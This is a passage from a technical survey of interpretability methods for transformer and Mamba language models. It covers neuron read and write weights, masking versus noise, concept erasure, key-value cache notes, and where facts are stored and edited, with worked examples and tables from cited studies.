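Their main experiments masked both the read and write weights but added no noise to either. A full comparison would use one neuron and one concept direction v, and would test removing v from the read weights, removing it from the write weights, and adding noise along v to each in turn. It would measure the same output every time, on prompts that do and don't activate the neuron, with random directions as controls.

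The formulas predict that if a neuron is silent because the concept is absent, none of the four weight edits should change anything. Any change to the read weights along v is multiplied by v·x, which is zero, and any change to the write weights is multiplied by the activation, which is also zero. To affect the written concept, the experimenter would have to intervene on the activation or the stream.

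### Neurons that write against what they read

So far, the example neuron does not change dimension 1. Real neurons often write to the same direction they read from, usually with the opposite sign. Kearney's 2023 thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, described neurons specialised in erasing or preserving information in the stream.

In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) measured how common this is. For each neuron, they averaged the slope of its activation with respect to the stream, which gives the direction the neuron effectively reads after normalisation. They then took the dot product of that direction with the write weights. A negative result means the write weights point partly opposite to the direction the neuron reads.

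In three training runs of a model with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons had write vectors that pointed against their read vectors, compared with half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the figure was 98.5%. To check that training had produced the pairing, Oh and colleagues kept all the read and write vectors but shuffled which belonged to which. Every trained model scored higher than all of the shuffled versions on a measure of how closely the vectors were matched.

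They also shuffled the write vectors partway through training, then continued training. The write vectors changed to fit the read vectors they were now paired with, while the read vectors changed little. The opposition appeared within the first few percent of training. It didn't form when they trained on the same tokens in random order, so it depends on something in the structure of language.

These figures come from models with ordinary neurons. The slope of a gated neuron can be negative when its gate is nearly closed, so the weights alone may give the wrong sign.

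Opposed weights change what an intervention measures. Suppose the example neuron also subtracts half a unit of France from dimension 1 for each unit of activation, and a later layer contains an identical neuron. On prompt A, the first neuron adds 2 units of Paris and lowers x₁ from 1.5 to 1. The later neuron then fires at 0.5 and adds 1 more unit of Paris, for a total of 3. If the experimenter zeroes the first neuron, x₁ stays at 1.5, and the later neuron fires at 1 and adds 2 units. Zeroing the first neuron therefore lowers Paris by only 1 unit, although that neuron was adding 2.

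The later neuron was active all along. It seems to compensate for the missing neuron because it has more left to read. It halves noise on the first neuron's activation in the same way, as long as it stays above its threshold.

Oh and colleagues found that only about a third of the matching in the middle layers of a real model came from individual neurons' own read and write weights. The rest came from pairs of neurons in which each reads the direction that the other writes. Zeroing one neuron therefore removes only a small part of a layer's opposition to what it has read.

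They also found that most neurons act through the weights that later layers read with, and few have a visible direct effect on the logits. Measuring only direct effects would therefore miss most of what these neurons do. Reversing the sign of the opposed write vectors shifted the model's output towards common tokens.

### Whether a neuron writes one concept or several

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons often did this, an experimenter who zeroed one couldn't tell which concept had mattered.

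They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the lens uses a matrix of slopes, averaged over many prompts and positions, that describes how a change in one layer's stream would alter the stream at the end of the network. The unembedding then turns the result into token scores. In effect, the lens estimates how a small push along a neuron's write vector would change those scores. Like weak noise, it measures sensitivity, but it keeps the direction of the change.

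Like other slope-based measures, the lens can miss a concept that becomes visible only after a later neuron crosses its threshold. Barez and colleagues add that it works on single tokens, although many concepts take several, and that it is informative mainly in the middle of a network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, this range was about 38–92% of the network's depth. The evidence for the 1% figure is therefore strongest for concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can name.

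Avrahamy and colleagues' search doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, although its 50 rounds per weight vector may seem to show that neurons write dozens of concepts. The search runs all 50 rounds whether or not it has run out of distinct concepts, and several of the directions it finds could concern the same subject. A weight vector can also have one concept at its positive end and another at its negative end, in which case the neuron adds one while subtracting the other.

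Tigges and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Shone and Dunlap's by tracing which components drive a neuron and which use its output. Most of the neurons they studied had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal importance.

The John neuron shows why the sign of an activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its write vector, which supports "John" because "John" lies at the vector's negative end. Zeroing the neuron on a prompt about John the Ripper removes that support. If the neuron was inactive, noise with an average of zero would add and subtract support for "John" equally often. A researcher who read the vector with the wrong sign would expect the opposite of what the neuron does. *Through the Looking Glass* found this to be a common hazard, since nearly half of the units that carry a prediction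 in gated models have negative activations.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes write vectors from different layers easier to compare. The earliest layers are probably an exception. In the main model in *Through the Looking Glass*, an edit made before the second layer kept only a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one made in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Noise of equal size on an early neuron and a late one may therefore change the network's output very differently.

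### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

A sparse autoencoder feature also has two vectors, one that determines when the feature is active and one that determines what it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. To steer a model, which means pushing its output towards a concept, they add the second vector to the stream, so the feature's name may not describe the result.

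Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, call features that mainly track patterns in the input "input features", and those with a recognisable effect on the output "output features". They scored each feature on both properties and found that few scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. The result fits Guo, Li and Chen's finding that a probe trained on a feature's activations poorly predicted the effect of changing the feature.

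Masking and perturbation can help tell the two kinds of feature apart. Suppose one feature is active whenever a text mentions France, but later layers ignore what it adds. Neither zeroing it on such texts nor adding more of it changes the answer. Suppose a second feature produces "Paris" but is inactive on the test texts. Zeroing it also has no effect, so zeroing alone can't distinguish the two features on these texts, but adding the second feature does change the answer.

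A feature's effect on steering should depend more on what later components read than on what activates the feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour. Anthropic describes the results in that series as preliminary.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on or off. They chose neurons for safety work by looking at both what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their write vectors did about as well as trained methods at steering.

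*Through the Looking Glass* set a spare unit's weights by hand, choosing read weights to make the unit fire on a particular subject and write weights to promote an answer the model didn't already associate with that subject. The answer rose from 578th to 1st among the model's predictions, and the loss on other text increased by a quarter of one percent.

The side effect was small because the unit was inactive on other prompts. In a version of the model with sigmoid activations, which never reach zero, a fact installed in one unit affected every prompt, and the edit needed a second part to cancel that effect. Zeroing an inactive unit can therefore miss the concept it writes, but the inactivity also keeps that concept from affecting unrelated text.

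### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often swap only part of a component's activation, such as its position along one direction, because a single concept may occupy only that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can mislead, because the direction may combine a part that only detects the concept with a part that could produce an answer but normally does nothing.

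Their argument works with just three numbers. Suppose a layer computes h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x from an input x, and the output is

Y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. Nothing reads h₁, although it tracks x perfectly. The output reads h₂, but h₂ is always zero.

A swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ can reproduce the donor's output without changing h₃, which carries x to the output in normal runs. If x is 1 in the current run and 5 in the donor run, the two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the swap adds half of 4 to each. The three numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. This match makes the direction seem to be where the layer holds x, but the swap produces it by using the information in h₁ to activate the pathway through h₂.

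Masking along the same direction is just as misleading. If the experimenter zeroes the layer's position along it in the run where x is 1, the numbers become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0, as though the layer had lost x. Random noise also makes this wrong direction look important, because unit noise along it moves the output by 1.41, compared with 1 for unit noise on h₃.

Swapping all of h₁ and h₂ exposes the problem, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. When swapping part of an activation has a larger effect than swapping all of it, that is a warning sign. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that nothing reads. Here that leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

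Makelov and colleagues reported directions of this kind in language models, on the sentences about Mary and John and on factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that explanations most researchers would find natural and desirable can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

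The example's arithmetic still shows that a successful swap can't by itself establish that a model normally uses a direction, but the reply makes it harder to say which real cases are illusions. Whether a pathway counts as dormant also depends on the test inputs. If h₂ were active on French text and the experimenter tested only English, the swap would have switched on a real mechanism in the wrong context. The threshold neuron on prompt B is a mechanism of this kind.

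### Erasing a concept from the embeddings and the layers

Concept erasure aims to edit a model's weights to remove knowledge of a subject, such as Harry Potter, while preserving the model's other abilities. It tests whether editing a single place is enough. Most methods edit the MLP layers, but the residual stream starts from the token embeddings, so the layers may still receive much of the information that identifies the subject.

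Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited both places. They represented token embeddings as sums of shared directions and looked for directions that belonged mainly to tokens associated with the subject. With e for a token's embedding and c for its estimated content about the subject, the edit is

e′ = e − δc

where δ sets the strength. If δ is 1, the edit removes the estimated content. Suslik and colleagues often got better results with larger values, which push the embedding past zero and towards the opposite of the concept.

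The multiple-choice questions covered 18 subjects, and guessing would score 25%. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4%. Editing only the MLP layers, with a method based on the same kind of decomposition, reduced the score to 43.8%. Editing only the embeddings reduced it to 45.8%, and editing both reduced it to 29.1%.

Editing both the embeddings and the MLP layers helped more when Suslik and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the edited models on a few paragraphs about the subject. Scores climbed back to 70% and 76% for two established methods that edit only the MLP layers. With the embedding edit added to these methods, the scores after retraining were 47% and 52%. When the decomposition method was used to edit both places, the model regained only 6 points, reaching 35%.

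The edits were fairly selective. No subject required changes to more than 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for more context.

Suslik and colleagues also compared masking with noise on the same tokens. In one condition they replaced each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary, and in another they added Gaussian noise whose size on each token was based on the size of the targeted edit. The table shows accuracy on the erased subjects.

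| Edit to the embeddings | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| Mean replacement | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| Targeted edit | 49.4 | 45.8 |

Suslik and colleagues suggest that noise and mean replacement leave much of the concept intact because they spread their effect over directions unrelated to it. This makes sense for noise, since on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length falls along any one direction in Llama's stream.

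It is less convincing for mean replacement, which gives all the edited tokens the same embedding, removing everything that distinguishes them, including the concept. The model can presumably still recognise the subject from the other words in the question and the answer choices. If so, the targeted edit may do more than mean replacement partly because it over-subtracts. This leaves an embedding that points away from Harry Potter, which could push later layers towards wrong answers, whereas an average embedding only lacks information about the subject. Comparing the methods with δ fixed at 1 would test this.

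The experiment shows that the embeddings of a few tokens matter a lot, but it doesn't show that they contain facts about the subject. They may mainly help later layers recognise the subject, as the Obama neuron may do. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

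Suslik and colleagues did not edit the unembedding because even small changes to it severely damaged the text the model generated. In Gemma, the embedding table and the unembedding are originally the same matrix. Someone with access to the edited weights could therefore undo the embedding edit by copying the unembedding into the embedding table.

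## Information written at one token and read at another

A neuron reads from and writes to one token position at a time, so a model can use information from earlier in the prompt only if attention heads move it to the current position. If a prompt gives a customer's account status near the beginning and asks for a decision a thousand tokens later, only the activations at earlier tokens contain the status and anything the model has computed from it.

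The keys at those tokens determine how much a head reads from each, and the values are what it reads. A token can read only from itself and earlier tokens, so later text never changes an earlier token's key or value. Software therefore stores them in the key-value cache and reuses them for every new token.

An experimenter can intervene on the writing by changing the components that shape the residual stream at the earlier token, on the stored information by changing the keys and values, or on the reading by changing the queries or head outputs at the later token.

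Swapping stored states between runs directly tests whether later tokens use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave a model addition problems in which it had to recall one of the numbers as a fact, with 100 meaningless dots before the answer. Replacing only the keys and values at the dots with those from a donor run on another problem moved the donor's answer from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions. The dots therefore held part of the calculation, though not enough to put the donor's answer first.

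*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) swapped the keys and values at one token while a model was writing a number. Swapping the values alone produced about 54% of the full effect on the next digit, and swapping the keys alone produced 14%. The remaining effect, roughly a third, appeared only when both were swapped together.

### A conclusion stored between the fact and the answer

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found that the heads that produce an answer mostly fetch a conclusion the model has already computed, rather than the fact the answer depends on. (Prefill is the pass in which a model processes the prompt before writing anything.) In one prompt, a customer asks for a refund, and a rule requires the model to refer requests from suspended users to another team. Changing the customer's role from verified administrator to suspended user should change the model's next action.

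Li replaced the keys and values at the tokens naming the role and left the rest of the cache unchanged. This barely changed the decision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the recovery was −0.028 on a scale where 0 is the decision with the old role and 1 is the decision after processing the new prompt from scratch. Recomputing everything after the role gave a recovery of 1.

The conclusion was stored mostly at punctuation and other delimiters later in the prompt, in what Li calls notes. Replacing the cached states at the eight most influential later tokens gave a recovery of 0.74–0.79 in three models, while replacing them at eight random later tokens gave at most 0.035. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on another task, where replacing the states at eight random tokens recovered about half of the decision.

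To check that the notes weren't just copies of the role, Li kept the role the same and reversed the correct action by changing one token in the rule. Transplanting the later states reproduced the full reversal, while transplanting the state at the changed token reproduced none of it.

Information written at later tokens matters less when the model can reread the original fact. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, replacing only the states at the role was enough to change the decision. When questions only asked for an attribute given in the prompt, the states at that attribute accounted for 0.25–0.63 of the answer.

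### Many writers and few readers

Li then looked for the heads that write and read the notes, using only 12 test instances. Li copied either head outputs or the residual stream's component along one direction from a run with one conclusion into a run with the opposite conclusion. That direction was the average difference in the residual stream at a note token between runs with the two conclusions.

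| Model | 12 read heads | Top write heads, at one note token | Conclusion direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.08 | near 0 | not given |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Twelve random heads at the reading end recovered about 0 in every model. The strongest read heads were in late layers, while most of the writing happened in middle layers. Li concludes that many components write the information and a few heads read it.

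The comparison exaggerates this difference. The model produces its decision at one token, so copying the read heads there captures nearly everything they contribute. The write heads act at many note tokens, but the experiment changed them at only one. Li acknowledges that this undercounts their effect. Changing them at all eight influential tokens would be a fairer test.

In Llama, injecting the direction had more than 20 times the effect of injecting a random one, although 12 instances are too few to establish that ratio precisely. In a run that already contained the direction, removing it eliminated only about 0.17 of the decision, so the model must store the conclusion redundantly, in other directions as well.

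Masking a single write head will therefore probably have little effect, even if the write heads together determine the answer, because other heads and other note tokens carry the same conclusion. Masking a single read head should do more, but not much. The strongest one in Llama recovered only 0.19 alone, compared with 0.59 for the top five together. These predictions come from copying experiments, so they need testing by masking, preferably with groups of heads and with all the note tokens included.

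### Removing information after other tokens have read it

An edit to a token's state affects only the heads that read that state in later layers. Suppose heads in layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 each copy a quarter of the information needed for an answer from one earlier token. Removing that information from the token after layer 12 stops the heads in layers 15 and 20 from copying it, but the heads in layers 5 and 10 have already copied half of it to later positions.

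In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much an edit can miss in this way. Armstrong put an answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", into the conversation and then asked another, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The link between the two questions is the log-odds of answering yes to the second when the first answer was "Yes", minus the log-odds when it was "No". The two conversations differ only in the token for the first answer, so the whole link comes from that token.

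For each of 22 models, Armstrong averaged the difference between the "Yes" and "No" states over many questions to get one shared direction g. The edit then replaced the stream's position along g with m, its average on ordinary text:

h′ = h − (h·g − m)g

The table shows how much of the link remained in the 19 instruction-tuned models.

| What the edit removed | Share of the link left |
|---|---|
| Shared direction at every token, through a band of layers | −0.03 to 0.15 |
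| Shared direction at the first answer only, in one layer | 0.16 to 0.88 |
| Random direction at every token, through the same band | 0.75 to 1.06 |

The first two edits differ in the number of layers as well as the number of tokens, but a further check shows that editing one token is enough if the edit starts early. When Armstrong removed the entire difference between "Yes" and "No" at the answer token in every layer, less than half a percent of the link remained. This result was guaranteed, since the edit makes the two conversations identical, but it means the weaker edit failed because it came too late or removed too little, not because it covered only one token.

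Differences between models support the timing explanation. In Qwen3-4B-Base, later tokens had read little of the answer before about layer 29, and removing the direction at layer 20 eliminated the link. In Gemma-2-27B, later tokens had begun reading the answer by about layer 9, and removing the direction around layer 38 left 0.88 of the link.

The random direction is a fairly weak control. On ordinary text, the stream in these models varies 1.8 to 63 times as much along g as along an average direction, so removing g usually changes the stream more than removing a random direction does. A direction with about as much variation as g would be a stricter control.

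Removing g everywhere also raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by a factor of 15, mostly because it changed the first token, where many heads place attention they don't need elsewhere. Leaving that token unchanged reduced the rise to 10% and still eliminated the link. Even with this precaution, Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer for only 60% of questions asked on their own, so in that model g also affects a general tendency to say yes or no.

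Armstrong's results also limit how far the finding about a few read heads applies. Copying the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads reproduced the whole link in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28–40% of it in the two largest. Li's head experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A head's role can also change with the prompt. In one version of Qwen3-4B, asking the model to act as an assistant instead of a survey respondent made the same ten heads push the second answer in the opposite direction.

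### Hiding a token does not erase what it contributed

Timing matters in the same way when an experimenter blocks attention to part of a prompt. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a history followed by an update. One history listed Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien. The update changed the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They then hid the original record of the creator and asked who had employed the creator according to the history.

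Three models still answered 74–82% of 600 such questions correctly after the record was hidden, compared with 86–97% when nothing was hidden. The later tokens' states already contained information from the record, which had been visible when they were computed. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed those states with the record hidden, accuracy fell by a further 20 to 41 percentage points. Moving the existing states to new positions, without recomputing their contents, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

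Blocking attention to a token tests whether later heads still need to read that token directly, but it can't show that the model has lost the information.

### Testing whether later steps use an edited value

An edit can change an answer without changing any value the model stores. Suppose a model holds the number 3 and has to add 2, and an edit makes it answer 9. The edit may have changed the stored 3 to 7, or it may have pushed the output towards 9. Changing the instruction to "double it" distinguishes these cases, because a model that now holds 7 should answer 14.

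Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a test of this kind on 7-billion-parameter models. They trained the models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they changed the bit's value in the residual stream at layer 12 but left the written token as it was. With s for the original state and s̃ for the edited one, the edit was

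z̃ = z + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where μ is the average stream in a given state and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions.

The scored cases were those in which the original and edited bits should lead to different next states. The model continued from the edited bit 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. After the same kind of edit in a random direction, it did so only about 2% of the time and nearly always continued from the original bit.

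When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the next state usually changed to match, so the edit did more than favour one answer. The edited value also persisted under the second set of rules with the model writing its own steps, where about 86% of cases followed it at each of the next three states.

A steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, although at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the bit. Later layers might still have converted the vector into a change to the stored bit, but the output alone doesn't show whether they did.

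The reading was more concentrated under the first set of rules than under the second. Under the first, blocking layer 22's attention from the token holding the bit to the position that predicts the next one removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the second, masking any single component removed at most 24%, and blocking four attention connections together removed about 69%. Masking components one at a time could easily have missed this second route, even though the edited value occupied only one or two directions under either set of rules.

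These models had learned to output every intermediate state. Models trained on the same moves but with only the final answers did no better than chance on the test, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models keep such variables.

### Memory in a recurrent model

Mamba, a recurrent design for language models, has no cache of separate tokens to look back at. Each channel instead carries a state of fixed size and updates it at every token:

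h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the channel's input and B_t determines how much of it enters the state. The forget gate A_t holds numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old state remains. By token t, the gates have multiplied token j's contribution by A_{j+1} × … × A_t. To keep 70% of that contribution for 100 tokens, the gate values have to average about 0.996. A single gate value of zero erases everything the channel held before that point.

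In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and asked it to complete one of them. The model recalled the first and last items better than those in the middle. They then looked for long-memory channels, in which more than 70% of the state's entries would keep at least 70% of an early contribution until the end of the list.

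Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' forget gates to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first item fell sharply, but zeroing the forget gates of an equal number of random channels had little effect. The intervention also reduced recall in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, though they had to use a looser definition of long memory to get the largest drop.

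The contrast with random channels follows partly from how the channels were selected. A channel that loses information quickly has nothing left of the first item by the end of the list, so erasing its early state can't harm recall much. The model's recall does depend on the channels that retain early items, which is the informative result.

Under the update equation, setting A_t to zero erases what the channel held before token t but keeps that token's own contribution, B_t x_t. Airlangga and colleagues instead describe the intervention as blocking early information from entering the channels. Setting A_t to zero at "Todd", for example, would erase "Mike likes" but still add "Todd". Recall could then fail because the channel had lost the connection between the names, even though it still held the answer.

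*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) tested a one-layer Mamba model on recalling the value paired with a given key. Removing the model's short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06, the level expected from guessing among the 16 values in the context. The state still held the values, but the model could no longer match them to their keys.

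## Where facts and memorised text are found

If a prompt asks for the capital of Ireland without naming Dublin, the answer has to come from the model's weights. Researchers have mostly looked for such facts in the MLP layers. A layer's output is the sum of n·w over its neurons, which resembles a table lookup. A neuron's read weights act as a key, its write weights w act as the value stored under that key, and its activation n measures how well the stream matches the key. On this view, a neuron that recalls the capital has read weights that match a stream about Ireland and capitals, and write weights that make "Dublin" more likely.

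The sum holds for every MLP layer, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence for this view by itself. The view adds something to the sum only if it includes the claim that real keys and values correspond to things people would recognise. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) reports that earlier researchers found different concepts in different neurons' write weights. The 2021 paper on knowledge neurons then linked single facts to small sets of neurons. In the Irish example, amplifying those neurons makes "Dublin" more probable.

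To find these neurons, the paper used integrated gradients. This method scales a layer's activations up from zero to their normal values and gives each neuron the score

score = n × (average slope of the answer's probability with respect to that neuron along the way)

The method can detect some backups that zeroing misses. In the earlier example where Y = a + b − ab and both components equal 1, zeroing either one doesn't change Y. If both grow together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to a falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the same holds for b, so each scores ½. But the method scales one layer at a time, so it can still miss a backup in another layer. Like zeroing, it also treats zero as absence.

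Amplification is a weak test of whether a neuron stores a fact. Raising the neuron's activation n adds more of its output vector w, so any neuron that writes "Dublin" passes the test, including one that normally does so in response to James Joyce. Suppression is a stronger test, but it shows only that the model depends on the neuron.

### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Many researchers have checked claims about where a model stores a fact by editing the model at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this is a valid check, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and restores clean MLP outputs, here five layers at a time. They then edited the fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the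 tracing effect at that layer.

Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed with the help of causal tracing. ROME adds a single new key and value to the write weights of one MLP layer. One edit was meant to make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". The measure of success was

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

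where P is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.92, for instance, gives a score of 0.9.

A large tracing effect did not predict a high edit score, although it should if edits work best where the fact is stored. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

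Those figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

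The largest gains came from a task of little practical use, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly even though noise had corrupted the subject. Only this task uses the same corrupted input as tracing. Tracing results may therefore reflect how a model recovers from noise and not carry over to ordinary prompts, which fits Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that the noise disturbs the mechanisms under study.

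The negative result doesn't depend on noise. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison by setting the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five neighbouring layers, and again found correlations near zero. The result also doesn't depend on facts being spread over the whole network, since tracing added only 0.2 points for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

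An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the original fact, because it only has to outweigh that fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 units of "Spain" to the residual stream, and an edit makes layer 20 add 10 units of "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden", although layer 5 still adds "Spain". Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. But they also point out that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so where a fact enters the stream should matter.

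Hase and colleagues' result refutes the assumption that tracing a fact tells you which layer to edit. The tracing map itself still stands, because it shows where restoring a clean value recovers an answer, whereas editing depends on where a new value can override one. They think that tracing correctly revealed the importance of MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average when it edits the model's response at that token. They question the use of a successful edit as proof of location, because if the same edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success in one place is very little evidence that the fact was there.

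The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit must preserve. Hase and colleagues checked whether the edited model could still describe the subject as it had before. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, although earlier layers were generally better on most others.

### Predicting the effect of a push

Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, ask a similar question about directions in the stream. From statements of a right and a wrong answer, they computed a direction for each of 3,000 quiz items and added it to the stream of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at several strengths:

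h′ = h + αv

The experimenters then measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed, and whether related knowledge or general ability got worse. This tests sensitivity, as adding random noise does, but the experimenters choose the direction of the change.

A push counted as having an effect only if the change it produced was larger than 95% of the changes produced by random directions. Because each direction was tried with both signs, random directions themselves passed this test for 9.5% of items at layer 7. The best of the computed directions passed for 13.1%. Counting only strengths that caused no measurable damage, the figures were 8.9% for random directions and 12.3% for the best computed direction. So for most items, a direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one gives no usable control at the strengths tested. The gap was much wider in a newer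 Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, where the best computed direction passed for 32.0% of items and random directions for 8.6%, regardless of damage.

Jing and colleagues then tried to predict which directions would work. Features of the direction itself, such as how cleanly it separates the two answers, added little. The response to a small push (α = 0.1) was the best predictor of the outcome at 0.25 and 0.5. In three models, predictions that included this response ranked a path with a given outcome above a path without that outcome 80–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

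Part of this success is unsurprising, because wherever the slope term dominates, a push of 0.25 should have 2.5 times the effect of a push of 0.1. The failure of the other features is more interesting, and it agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who used a different kind of intervention. But "memory" is used broadly here. One item is a question about how long the polarisation of carbon nuclei takes to fall to a given level, with 72.0 and 56.6 seconds as the two answers. A small model is unlikely to have stored that, so some of the directions may have failed because there was no fact to control.

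### Text planted in chosen weights

Nobody knows where a trained model stores a given fact, so neither tracing nor editing can show whether a method found the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia avoided this problem by choosing where to store the text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' write weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

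Each of five methods then took the altered model and the sentence as input and returned 1% of the neurons in every layer. The table shows what percentage of the chosen neurons each method found.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
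| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Size of activation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from network pruning, which removes unnecessary neurons. Both methods learn a mask over many neurons at once, so they can account for how neurons combine.

In GPT-2 XL, zeroing found only about one in 25 of the neurons that store the planted sentence. The sentence is spread over roughly 3,000 neurons, each of which may contribute very little. Zeroing also removes a neuron's entire output. If training changed the write weights from w to w + Δw, only n·Δw belongs to the planted sentence, but zeroing removes n·(w + Δw). A neuron needed for all English text will therefore score highly even if it stores none of the planted sentence.

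Integrated gradients did about as well as zeroing in every model where both were tested. Integrated gradients can detect backups within a layer, so such backups are probably not the main reason zeroing did badly. Activation size did poorly, which confirms that a neuron can be very active on a text without storing any of it.

Even the best scores may understate how well the methods work, because some of the neurons chosen for training may hardly have changed. Chang and colleagues also planted sentences in only 0.1% of the neurons, so that each neuron contributed more to recalling them. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete then found 47.5% of those neurons when limited to selecting 0.1% of all neurons, compared with 14.3% for zeroing.

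The benchmark is limited because ordinary training doesn't confine a text to randomly chosen write weights, so Chang and colleagues also tested text that models had already memorised. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including the MIT software licence, the signs of the zodiac and the digits of pi. They gave the model the start of a passage, zeroed the neurons that a method had picked for that passage, and checked how much of the continuation the model still produced. The other memorised passages served as controls.

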